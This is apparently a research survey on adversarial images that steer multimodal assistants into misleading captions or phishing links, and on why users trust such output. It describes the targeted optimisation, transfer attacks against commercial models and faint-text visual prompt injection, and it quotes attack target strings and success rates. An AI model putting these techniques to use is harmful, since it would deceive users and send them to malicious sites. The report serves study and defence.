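# Misleading captions and malicious links from adversarially manipulated images, and why users trust them

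## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A multimodal assistant is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are examples, and people use them to describe photographs, identify places and products, and check whether a news picture is genuine. An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered so that such a system gives a wrong answer, or an answer the attacker chose, while the picture still looks ordinary to a person.

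Suppose a traveller finds a photograph of a little-known monument on social media, uploads it to an assistant and asks where it is. The assistant answers in its usual confident tone and recommends a web page for booking tickets. The page's address does not appear in the photograph. The person who posted the photograph chose the reply, including the address, and adjusted the pixels until a model produced it. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) showed that changes they judged hardly visible could make an open research model produce false news or direct users to a malicious site.

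A caption is the text a model produces to describe an image, and here the word also covers the model's answers to questions about the image. A hidden link, such as the booking address in the example, is one that a viewer cannot see in the picture but that the manipulation makes the assistant output.

### Attacker, honest user and provider

The traveller's case involves three parties. The attacker alters the image and puts it where others will find it. The honest user uploads it and asks an ordinary question. The provider is the company that runs the assistant. It takes no part in the manipulation, but its product delivers the result to the user. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, assume that the attacker controls only the pixels, not the user's question, the provider's hidden instructions or the model. They also point out that the provider's interface can turn an address in the reply into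 a clickable link inside an application the user trusts.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that the provider's reputation also matters to the attacker, because a model not known for honesty would have no authority to exploit. They count an attack as successful only if the model's response serves the attacker's aim and an observer (here, the user) cannot tell the exchange from a harmless one. A conspicuously altered image fails this test even if it produces the intended response, and so does an invisible change that doesn't affect the response.

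These attacks differ from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make a model produce material that its safety training forbids. Much of the early research on attacks through images concerned jailbreaking. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists fourteen attacks, of which ten assume a malicious user, three assume a third party, and one considers both. A jailbreaker knows that the image is doctored and does not care how it looks, whereas a third party needs an image that an unsuspecting person will upload. The two kinds of attack also call for different safeguards. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the traveller's question is not harmful. The wording of a false place name or a link to a ticket office is not forbidden either, so a refusal would be hard to trigger.

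Prompt injection is a more closely related attack. OpenAI describes it as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model by slipping instructions into the conversation. In visual prompt injection, the instructions are inside an image, often as written words. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested could recognise text placed in a picture, but only the larger ones correctly followed it instead of the user's question. Such an attack relies on the model's ability to read text and follow instructions. The attacks in this report mostly need neither ability, because they change the numbers that represent the picture to the model.

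### How a picture becomes words

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A neural network called a vision encoder turns this grid into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent what the picture shows to the language model. One version of CLIP, a widely used family of encoders, produces an embedding of 768 numbers for a whole picture. These numbers act as coordinates. CLIP's training placed pictures close to captions that fit them, so a picture's position roughly reflects its content. Photographs of dogs, for example, lie near each other and near the words "a dog".

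A connecting module then passes the encoder's output to the language model. In some systems, the module simply converts one set of numbers to another; in others, the language model uses the image numbers repeatedly as it writes. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the question, the tokens already written and the encoder's numbers, which are the model's only information about the image. If those numbers match the numbers for a giraffe, the model will naturally describe a giraffe, even though the user sees a bus.

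A simplified calculation shows how tiny changes to pixels can move the encoder's output a long way. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose one number in the embedding were the sum of these values, some counted positively and others negatively, and every value shifted by one step. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 390. If someone who knows the signs chooses each direction to push the sum the same way, it moves by 150,528, nearly 400 times as far, although the individual changes are no larger.

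A real encoder is far more complicated than a sum, but it behaves approximately like one for very small changes, so an attacker with a copy of the encoder can compute which direction to move each pixel. The attacker takes a small step, recomputes the directions and repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times. Camera noise is not chosen to change the encoder's output, which suggests why a model can cope well with grainy photos and still fail on manipulated ones.

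### How much change, and what counts as success

Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. They usually write it as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 1/255, a value of 120 may become 119, 120 or 121 and nothing else. In symbols, if *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one and ε the budget, the rule is

‖*x′* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε,

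where the expression on the left means the largest difference found at any one value. The rule says nothing about how many values may change, and an attack will normally change most of them. Budgets in this field cover a wide range.

| Budget | A value of 120 may become | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 119 to 121 | Schlarmann and Hein, 2023, smaller budget |
| 4/255 | 116 to 124 | Schlarmann and Hein, 2023, larger budget |
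| 8/255 | 112 to 128 | Zhang and colleagues, most images |
| 16/255 | 104 to 136 | Liu and Lao |
| 32/255 | 88 to 152 | Zhang and colleagues, medicine packages with prominent lettering |

A result at a perturbation budget of 32/255 is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do at 1/255, and readers who see the word "imperceptible" should check which budget was used.

Clean accuracy is how often a model is right on clean inputs, which are unmanipulated images. Robust accuracy is how often it is right under a specified attack. On one set of questions about photographs, for example, the model in the 2023 experiment scored 34.72% on the original images and 1.92% after an attack at 1/255. A robust accuracy figure applies only to a particular attack at a particular budget, and a stronger attack may lower it. Clean accuracy does not show how far a model's accuracy will fall under attack.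 NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

Those scores come from an untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong output. A targeted attack seeks a particular output, such as a chosen sentence or address, and is usually harder. The attack success rate is the share of manipulated images for which the attacker meets the stated goal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that goal. Liu and Lao show that an attack can disturb many answers but rarely deliver the attacker's message. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, with one answer in each pair given to a clean photograph and the other to its altered version. By their automatic measure, the manipulation disturbed 66.4% of the answers. Only 50 answers, or 0.756%, contained even a fragment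 of what the attacker wanted, and two contained it word for word. Their method makes a single general-purpose image and transfers its effect to other photographs. This is less direct than optimising each photograph for its own target, so the low figure does not carry over to attacks that do so.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attack uses full access to the victim model, including its internal numbers. Anyone can get this access if the developer has published the model, but the commercial assistants that most people use do not offer it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on other models and then tries it on the victim, hoping it will respond the same way. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) considers a case in between, where the attacker has full access to only the vision encoder, and notes that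 an image made against a public encoder may then work on any system that uses the same one.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard terms for the user's side of the problem come from research on autopilots, industrial controllers and other automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. For example, a traveller trusts the assistant when they believe its answer about the monument, and relies on it when they open the booking page.

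A person may trust an answer but not act on it for lack of time, or click a link out of curiosity while doubting it. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a survey of users' trust in an assistant what those users would do with a link, or from a count of clicks what they believed. Overreliance means acting on an output that is wrong.

Calibration is how closely trust matches what a system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in ability. A user who trusts an assistant equally on a sharp photograph of a famous tower and on a blurred label has poor resolution. For adversarial images, trust should be compared with the system's reliability on the image at hand, because an assistant that is right nineteen times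 in twenty may be almost certain to fail on an image manipulated to fool it.

### The 2023 conjecture as a chain

Schlarmann and Hein claimed in 2023 that because a multimodal model's answers on clean images are generally reliable, or at least harmless, an honest user who does not notice that an image has been manipulated "might therefore trust the fake information" or follow a link to a malicious site. They offered this as a plausible consequence of their attack, but their experiments measured the model's output, not how users responded to it. The claim is also about assistants in general. Few people would learn to depend on the model they attacked, which answered only about a third of the questions in the test above correctly even without an attacker.

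The conjecture holds only if four things happen in sequence:

1. Control: the attacker can make the assistant produce the chosen output.
2. Concealment: the user does not notice that anything is wrong.
3. Reliance: the assistant's past reliability leads the user to act on the output.
4. Harm: the action costs the user, or somebody else, something.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance that a given user comes to harm is the product of four conditional probabilities. As an invented example, if each step succeeded half the time, one user in sixteen would be harmed, or 625 out of 10,000. Scale matters because a single image posted online can affect many people, as Schlarmann and Hein (2026) stress in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*. But even an attacker with perfect control over the model's answer causes no harm if users spot the trick or ignore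 the answer.

Control is the step that researchers have measured repeatedly, with different models, budgets and targets. Even so, average success rates can understate or overstate what an attacker would achieve. Zhang and colleagues regard their own rates as lower bounds, because an attacker who can test images on the real assistant before posting them will discard the failures. An attacker who can't test them has to post images without knowing whether they will work, and may do worse than the averages.

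Concealment has had much less scrutiny. Papers commonly set a perturbation budget and assume that it makes the changes invisible; *Attention Hijacking* (2026), for instance, states that its bound keeps them imperceptible. But imperceptibility depends on human eyesight, so a limit on pixel values cannot establish it without people looking at the pictures. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attacks are not fully imperceptible and that traces can show in high-resolution images even at 4/255 or 8/255. Even when the picture looks normal, the model's answer can reveal the attack. In one of their tests, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, brandless shoes and identified them as Air Jordans, which an attentive shopper might well find odd. A user who asks about a monument and is told to reset a password has a similar clue.

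The gap is wider for reliance and harm. Zhang and colleagues rightly ask what an attacker can make a person believe, and observe that earlier work had not asked this, but their experiments score models' responses. A high success rate shows that the false sentence reached the screen. Evidence on whether the person reading it believed it, opened the link or lost anything as a result must come from other work, mostly research that did not involve adversarial images.

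## How an image is made to produce a chosen caption

To control an assistant's answer, an attacker first writes the sentence they want, for instance "Please reset your password", and then searches for small changes to a photograph that will make the model produce it. The photograph does not need to be related to the sentence.

### Scoring the target word by word

At each point in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate the probability of any sentence, for a given picture and question, by multiplying the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For an untouched photograph of horses, "Please reset your password" is extremely unlikely. The attacker tries to raise that sentence's probability as far as the perturbation budget allows.

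Schlarmann and Hein write the task as a minimisation. When the attacker alters only the picture that the user asks about, it becomes

min over *δ* of −Σₗ log *p*(*ŷ*ₗ | *ŷ*₁ … *ŷ*ₗ₋₁, *z*, *q* + *δ*), subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here *q* is the original picture, *δ* the pixel changes, *ŷ*₁, *ŷ*₂ and so on the tokens of the target sentence, *z* the text that accompanies the picture (such as the user's question) and ε the budget. The attacker looks for the pixel changes within the budget that make the target sentence most probable, scoring each token as if the target's earlier tokens had already appeared. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign means that the attacker wants a low score. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the score, whereas one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9, so the search gains most from making the least likely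 tokens more probable.

If the model always outputs its most probable next token, the target sentence appears once each of its tokens is more probable than every alternative, which can happen before the score reaches zero.

An untargeted attack uses nearly the same expression. The attacker replaces the target caption with a correct one and maximises the sum, which lowers the correct caption's probability without favouring any particular alternative.

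### Captioning systems before chatbots

The targeted method is older than today's assistants. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used it against Show-and-Tell, a captioning system that joined an image-recognition network to a simpler language network than those in current chatbots. They gave each of 1,000 photographs a randomly chosen target caption and obtained exactly that caption for 95.8% of them. The system captioned a stop sign, for example, as a brown teddy bear lying on a bed. Their method penalised the total size of the change and did not cap the change to each pixel value, so their result cannot be expressed on the 1/255 scale.

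Chen and colleagues also tested whether fooling the image-recognition network would be enough to control the caption. They altered photographs until that network assigned every one to a wrong category of their choice, then gave the same photographs to the full captioning system. The wrong category, or a broader word for it, appeared in only 34.5% of captions with one method and 22.4% with another. A captioning system can write a practically unlimited number of sentences, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to search through the language network as well.

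The attacker's choice of caption was limited because Show-and-Tell could write only the kinds of sentence it had learned from its training captions. Chen and colleagues therefore took their targets from captions it had already produced for other photographs. A request to reset a password was presumably beyond what it could write. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, described attacks on captioning as less popular than attacks on other vision tasks and predicted a gradual rise. Assistants built on large language models have since removed the limit on target captions, because they can write a phishing message as fluently as an image description.

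### The 2023 experiment on OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an old open research model with nine billion parameters that combines a CLIP vision encoder with a language model. Users can give it a few captioned example pictures before the one they want described, and Schlarmann and Hein tested it with no examples and with four. They counted a targeted attack as successful only if the output contained the exact target sentence. Each attack in the table ran for 500 steps.

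| Target sentence | Budget | No example images | Four examples, only the user's picture altered | Four examples, all pictures altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 1/255 | 51.66% | 53.20% | 86.00% |
| "Please reset your password" | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1/255 | 4.00% | 4.3% | 23.20% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4/255 | 83.80% | 89.3% | 100% |

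The column without example images is closest to ordinary use of an assistant. The higher rates in the last column depend on the attacker also controlling the example images.

The success rate counts a sentence with one wrong word as a failure, so Schlarmann and Hein also report BLEU-4, which scores how closely the wording of two texts matches, from 0 to 100. For the password sentence at 1/255, the BLEU-4 score was 51.51, almost the same as the success rate, which suggests that most pictures produced either the whole sentence or nothing much like it. For the vaccination sentence, the score was 10.04 and the success rate was 4.00%, so a few of the failures probably came close.

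Schlarmann and Hein attribute the gap between the two targets to length. The password sentence has four words and the vaccination sentence has eight. If an altered picture gave each word a 90% chance of being correct, the model would complete a four-word sentence 66% of the time and an eight-word sentence 43% of the time. A longer sentence also requires the same small set of pixel changes to satisfy more conditions at once. Two sentences are thin evidence for a general rule because they also differ in content, although the vaccination sentence reads more like a caption, which might have been expected to make it easier to produce.

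The attack succeeds much more often when the attacker uses more computation. In a separate test on 100 photographs at 1/255, the success rate was 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 5,000. Schlarmann and Hein do not name the target sentence for this test. They stopped at 500 steps in the main experiment because running more on so many pictures would have taken too much computation. An attacker who needs only one picture to work can run the search for longer, so the 1/255 figures in the table probably understate what was possible against this model. They also report that 5,000 steps worked better than 500 for the vaccination sentence, even at the smaller budget, but they give no rate.

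Making a caption wrong without choosing what it said took much less work. Schlarmann and Hein measured the damage with CIDEr, which compares a model's caption with captions written by people and gives more weight to distinctive words. The lowest score is zero and there is no fixed maximum; the best captioning model at the time scored 155.1 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. On 1,000 of these photographs, without example images, OpenFlamingo's score fell from 84.01 to 9.59 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.69 at 4/255. Schlarmann and Hein also shuffled human captions so that they no longer matched their photographs, and these averaged 3.01, higher than the model's captions at the larger budget.

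In the 100-photograph test, ten steps lowered the score to 38.57, while ten steps of the targeted attack had not succeeded once. But the resulting captions would be of little use to a fraudster, because the attacker did not choose them and a user might well notice they were wrong. At 1/255, one caption changed from a herd of horses to a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. At 4/255, another changed from a group of giraffes to the words "spider web" repeated over and over. Schlarmann and Hein did not test whether users notice such mistakes.

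### One picture for any question

The OpenFlamingo experiment used a fixed prompt, but someone who posts a photograph online cannot know how a stranger will word a question about it. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) proposed optimising the picture against a set of questions a user might plausibly ask. They attacked the seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and PandaGPT, two open chatbots. In one example, a user asks PandaGPT to describe an altered image and receives a phishing message.

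Bagdasaryan and colleagues got the caption they wanted by adjusting the picture's pixels according to the text that came out, regardless of the internal numbers that represented the picture. They had first tried two more obvious approaches, which failed. Writing the instruction into the picture as visible text had no effect on these two models. Trying to give the picture the same internal numbers as a written sentence, so that the language model would treat one as the other, failed because the picture encoder and the text encoder produce different kinds of numbers, a mismatch researchers call the modality gap. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole picture into a list of numbers no longer than the one its language model uses for a single token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

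Bagdasaryan and colleagues present a proof of concept and report no success rates. They did not limit the size of their changes to the images or try to hide them. They also showed that an injected instruction can affect later turns of a conversation.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues supplied the missing measurements in *Image Hijacks* (2024, first released in 2023). They attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, trying to make it reply "Download the guide at malware.com for an interactive tour!" to anything a user typed. They optimised the image on a large set of general instructions, then tested it on 1,000 instructions not used in the optimisation. They counted only exact matches as successes, because a garbled address would lead nowhere and might make the user suspicious.

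Bailey and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. No single target sentence can do this, because the false answer depends on the question. Instead, they recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to its next tokens when the false claim was typed into the conversation, and searched for an image that produced the same probabilities. They then asked 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower stands and graded the replies by hand.

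| Budget | Exact sentence with web address | Answers consistent with the tower being in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not tested | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% |

These percentages count questions, whereas those for OpenFlamingo count pictures. Bailey and colleagues also used a different model and required a nine-word sentence whatever the user asked, so their 0% at 1/255 does not contradict the 51.66% that Schlarmann and Hein found at the same budget. The 94% that Bailey and colleagues found at 4/255 shows that a target of this length is not hard to reach with a slightly larger budget.

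A fixed sentence is easy to obtain, but it will be out of place in most conversations. The false belief about the tower is far more adaptable. When asked which river runs beside the tower, LLaVA named the Tiber. But the attack that plants this belief succeeded only 40% of the time at a perturbation limit of 32/255, where the changes are much harder to hide.

Bailey and colleagues also tested a different restriction on the attacker, who could change the pixels in one small square by any amount but had to leave the rest of the picture alone. A square covering 7% of the picture produced the web-address sentence 95% of the time if it stayed in the same place. If its position varied, it had to cover about half the picture to work reliably.

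### Results on later open models

Wang, Wang and colleagues attacked other open models, namely LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL, in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are newer than OpenFlamingo but well behind the models of late 2026.

Wang and colleagues found that the usual search, which takes a step and then cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, failed to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence. They instead used a smooth function that always keeps the change within the budget. Chen and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2017 to keep pixel values valid. Wang and colleagues also used the direction of earlier steps to help determine each new one. On Phi-3, the two changes together raised the success rate from 71% to 96% and reduced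 the average number of steps from 104 to 26.

Their main test of chosen sentences combined five questions with ten pictures and ten targets. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% depending on the model and question, and averaged about 90%. They do not give a budget for these results, although their experiments generally use 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. It is also unclear how strictly they scored the answers. They describe exact matching as suitable for this task, but also provide instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the target had "manipulated" the answer, which is a looser test. The 90% average is therefore hard to compare with the figures for OpenFlamingo or those of Bailey and colleagues.

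Sample outputs in the paper's preprint show that the attack can control what a model writes, though the result can be awkward. Given altered versions of a photograph of boiling pasta, all four models wrote the same caption about friends gathered around a pizza. Someone who wasn't looking closely might accept that caption. In another example, the user asked which part of a picture of a coin jar suggested movement, and all four models replied with a phrase about a fashionable person in the rain.

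A different test by Wang and colleagues is more worrying, because the false answer fits the question. They took 518 photographs, chose an object in each and asked the models whether it was there. On clean photographs, the models wrongly denied it between 0.34% and 6.69% of the time, depending on the model. On images manipulated at 4/255, every model denied it at least 98.97% of the time. If the attacker can guess what the user will ask, a short, relevant false answer seems to be among the easiest outputs to obtain. Bailey and colleagues had much more trouble with the Eiffel Tower because they needed one picture to support many related false answers.

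Some of these false answers persisted when the question was rephrased. In examples from Wang and colleagues, LLaVA was shown a picture altered at 16/255 and named Vint Cerf as the inventor of the World Wide Web each time. They give only a handful of such cases, too few to show how often this happens.

Schlarmann and Hein, and Bailey and colleagues, had obtained exact sentences two years before Wang and colleagues presented their attack as the first to control a model's output precisely. Wang and colleagues add a faster search and evidence from four more models. They also report that longer targets are harder to produce, which supports the earlier finding about length. They acknowledge that their images transfer poorly from one kind of model to another.

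All the attacks so far require a new search for each picture. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) looked for a single pattern that an attacker could paste onto any photograph. Parekh attacked BLIP, a 2022 captioning model that divides a picture into small square patches, using a pattern computed from a small set of photographs and tested on 50 others. Changing seven of the 577 patches, about 1.2% of the picture, succeeded 94% of the time for ordinary words, 96% for insults and 95% for offensive slang. With three patches, the rate for ordinary words was 52%.

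These rates look very different from the 0.756% that Liu and Lao found when they tried to spread an attacker's message through a general-purpose image, but Parekh set an easier task. The target captions were all phrases like "a picture of a balloon", and sample outputs such as "a balloon with a heart on it" suggest that the key word alone was enough. The noise inside the seven patches was also not limited to small pixel changes. Parekh expects so few patches to go unnoticed, but no viewers checked the pictures, and squares of strong noise may be easier to spot than a faint change across the whole image.

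The method appeals to attackers because, once the pattern exists, adding it to another thousand photographs takes almost no computation. Even a single word can do harm if it is a slur in a description that software reads aloud to a blind person. Parekh argues that slang would also get past filters that look for banned words, but the reported rates measure only whether BLIP produced the terms. The method needs full access to the model, and Parekh tested the pattern only on BLIP.

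## Whether the attacks reach the assistants people use

Most of the attacks described so far need a copy of the model, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An attacker who uploads a picture gets back text, which does not show how to change the pixels to make the attack work. The attacker could try to work this out by sending a great many slightly different pictures and comparing the replies, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, consider that too slow and expensive to be practical for many large models.

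The usual alternative is a transfer attack, which is computed on open models called surrogates. Dong and colleagues tried this on Google's Bard chatbot in 2023, and researchers have since tested stronger versions on newer commercial models.

### Why a picture made on one model can fool another

The surrogate is often a vision encoder rather than a whole assistant. Many encoders learn from broadly similar pictures and captions, so they represent many things in similar ways. If small changes to a photograph of a dog make several open encoders treat it as a kite, a closed encoder may make the same mistake.

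How often an altered picture fools an assistant depends heavily on how similar the assistant's encoder is to the surrogate encoder used to compute the changes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, measured this on LLaVA, whose encoder is a large version of CLIP. When they used that same encoder to compute the changes, LLaVA's captions became wrong for 55.4% of pictures. The rate fell to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder and to 34.2% with SigLIP, which also learned from pictures paired with text. With DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, it was 19.6%. The makers of commercial assistants do not disclose their encoders, so an attacker has to guess which surrogate is most similar.

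A transferred attack succeeds only if the changes to the picture alter the numbers that the victim's encoder produces, and those numbers then change what its language model writes. Either step can fail because models rely on different parts of a picture. For each model, Zhang, Bai and colleagues marked the fifth of the picture that seemed to matter most, then measured how much these areas overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no shared area) to 1 (the same area). LLaVA and a CLIP encoder of the type it uses scored 0.112, while two areas of that size chosen at random would score about 0.11. Such maps are only a rough guide to what a model uses, but they suggest that an attacker who targets what matters to the encoder may hit what matters to the chatbot only by chance.

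Attackers can make success more likely by computing the changes on several encoders at once, which discourages changes that exploit the quirks of a single encoder. They can also crop or resize the picture at random during the search, so the result depends less on exact pixel positions. The grounding-driven attack also concentrates the changes on the parts of the picture most closely related to a short description of it. Hiding those parts damaged a model's captions more than hiding the same amount of the picture at random.

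Using several surrogate models and varying the inputs seem to account for most of the gain in success rate against commercial models. With a single surrogate, the grounding-driven attack succeeded no more than 20% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, even with a perturbation limit of 16/255. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates and varied inputs, it succeeded on 80.0% of images with GPT-4o and 66.8% with Gemini.

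### Captions with the wrong meaning

Those percentages depend on what counts as success. The easiest goal is any caption with the wrong meaning. A caption that makes a claim the attacker chose, in any wording, is harder to get. An exact string is harder still. In a web address, for example, one wrong character sends the user somewhere else or nowhere.

The grounding-driven attack aims only to make a model describe a picture wrongly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave another multimodal model the original photograph and the attacked model's caption for the altered version. They asked whether the caption could reasonably describe the photograph, and counted "no" as a success. The attack succeeded on 81.7% of pictures with GPT-5.4, so the newer model was no harder to fool than GPT-4o. The method from the 2023 Bard study, rerun with the same three encoders and varied inputs, succeeded on 45.7% of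 pictures with GPT-4o, 36.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 53.3% with GPT-5.4. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the rates on those could be quite different.

The results depend somewhat on which model judges the captions. When four judge models assessed the same 100 captions, they all agreed on 82. The 8/255 budget in this method is an average, so the attack can make larger changes in the parts of the picture it concentrates on. A viewer might notice those more easily than a change of 8/255.

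The same team tried the attack on chest X-rays, using a single surrogate. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong diagnosis for 61% of 100 altered images. In one example, its diagnosis changed from lung opacity to COVID-19, and both answers came with high stated confidence and a list of supporting findings. But there is no matching figure for the unaltered X-rays, and general-purpose models make many mistakes without an attack, so ordinary misdiagnosis may account for a good part of the 61%. In another of the team's tests, on questions about writing in photographs, GPT-4o's failure rate was 19.4% on unaltered pictures and 43.0% on altered ones.

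Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, report similarly high success rates from a test that is less relevant to an honest user. Their contrastive attack pushes a model's numerical representation of a picture away from those of its own captions and towards those of unrelated captions. They then asked commercial models whether the picture showed what a sentence described, yes or no, and apparently counted a wrong answer as a success. The rate was 78.61% on GPT-5, 79.02% on Claude 4.5 and 52.06% on Gemini 2.0, compared with 23.88%, 21.80% and 6.96% without an attack.

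However, they altered the sentence as well as the picture. In their sample sentences, a baseball catcher became "a baseball lego", and a man taking a photograph became a man who "rights" one. A model is correct to deny that a picture shows a baseball lego, so part of the increase may come from the altered text. In the traveller's case, the attacker has no control over the question.

Li and colleagues also asked commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, to describe a few altered pictures in their own words. For the same picture, one model described a child in a dark blue hood, another a man with Māori facial tattoos, and a third a man with short blonde hair, a plaid shirt and a tie. At least two of these descriptions must be badly wrong, but an attacker could not have known in advance what any of the models would write. Some replies also called the picture surreal or mentioned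 a distorted, dream-like filter, a hint that something was wrong with it. Li and colleagues present these replies as illustrations and report no success rate for them.

### Captions that make a chosen claim

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether an attacker can choose what a commercial model describes. They paired 100 photographs at random with one-sentence descriptions of other scenes. An image generator produced several pictures of each described scene, and the attack altered the paired photograph until three CLIP encoders produced similar numbers for it and for the pictures that best fit the description. Using several pictures made the result depend less on the details of any one.

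They then asked each model what the photograph showed. GPT-4 judged whether the attack had made the reply wrong and whether the reply matched the chosen description in meaning.

| Model | Wrong caption, 8/255 | Chosen scene, 8/255 | Wrong caption, 16/255 | Chosen scene, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% | 97% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 37% | 8% | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 3% | 67% | 26% |

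With the perturbation limited to 8/255, a wrong caption was three times as common as the attacker's chosen one on GPT-4o and about eight times as common on Claude 3.5. The gap narrowed at 16/255, but the search also ran for 300 steps instead of 100, so the higher limit may not fully explain the change. Results on open models did not predict these results well. At 8/255, the method put the chosen scene into 96.4% of the captions from one version of LLaVA and 73.4% of those from a newer, much larger version.

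In the examples from the larger budget, GPT-4o described a monkey as a baseball player about to pitch, and Gemini described a box as a person launching a kite. A user who can see the monkey is unlikely to believe that description. Most attackers would want a more believable mistake, such as the wrong name for a monument, and random pairings of pictures and scenes do not show how hard such a mistake is to produce. Grok identified worn-out shoes as Air Jordans, which is closer to what a fraudster would need and shows that a commercial model can be made to make a false claim with some commercial value. Claude 3.5 described one of the scenes the attackers had chosen, a cat near a window, but called the picture a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering", which might make a user suspicious.

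Even at the lowest success rate in the table, on Claude 3.5 at 8/255, an attacker who can first test pictures on the real assistant would find about three in 100 that work. But the researchers tested the models through APIs. A consumer app may resize or compress an uploaded picture and give the model hidden instructions, so a picture that works in one setting could fail in the other.

Success rates for the same method also vary between papers. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of over 90% for an earlier method, M-Attack, in captioning tests on commercial models such as GPT-4o. In the tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, M-Attack had a 47% success rate on GPT-4o at 16/255. The original M-Attack work aimed to reproduce the content of another photograph, whereas the later test started from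 a written description. A difference in scoring may have widened the gap.

### Text hidden in the picture

An attack that steers a picture towards a scene has little control over wording, because the closed language model describes the scene in its own words. Some messages, such as "reset your password", do not correspond to any scene.

An attacker can also deliver such a message through visual prompt injection, by writing words in the image. This takes little effort because it needs no surrogate model or long search for pixel changes, and text can express things that a scene cannot. But unlike a pixel attack, it works only if the model reads the text and follows it. In the 2025 tests mentioned earlier, only the larger models did so reliably, so more capable models may be easier to attack this way.

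Injected text is also hard to conceal, because people can usually read any words that a model can read easily. Ding and colleagues consider ordinary text injections conspicuous to users and easier for filters to catch.

Ding and colleagues' own attack combines the two routes. They add the message as very faint text, then make further small changes so that open encoders give the photograph numbers like those of a plain picture of the same words. All the changes, including the text, stay within 16/255. They found that the faint text had little influence by itself unless the user asked whether the picture contained any text. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54% without the faint text, and to 22% without the comparison with a picture of the words.

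An older method, which compared the photograph with the sentence itself instead of a picture of it, reached only 3%. This fits what Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2023, when one of their approaches failed because of a mismatch between picture and text encoders. Ding and colleagues consider their altered pictures hard to tell from the originals, but they support this with examples rather than a test on viewers.

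### How close the attacks come to exact wording

Ding and colleagues tested two kinds of target reply, using 100 pictures for each. In the captioning test, the target was a short recommendation, such as "Search ICML website" (ICML is a machine-learning conference). In the other test, it was the answer "None of the above" to science questions. They describe their stricter measure as requiring the exact target sentence, but in practice a language model scored how similar the reply was to the target in meaning, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success.

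| Model | Recommendation: success rate | Recommendation: average similarity | "None of the above": success rate | "None of the above": average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.339 | 82% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.249 | 58% | 0.576 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.348 | 79% | 0.787 |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.020 |

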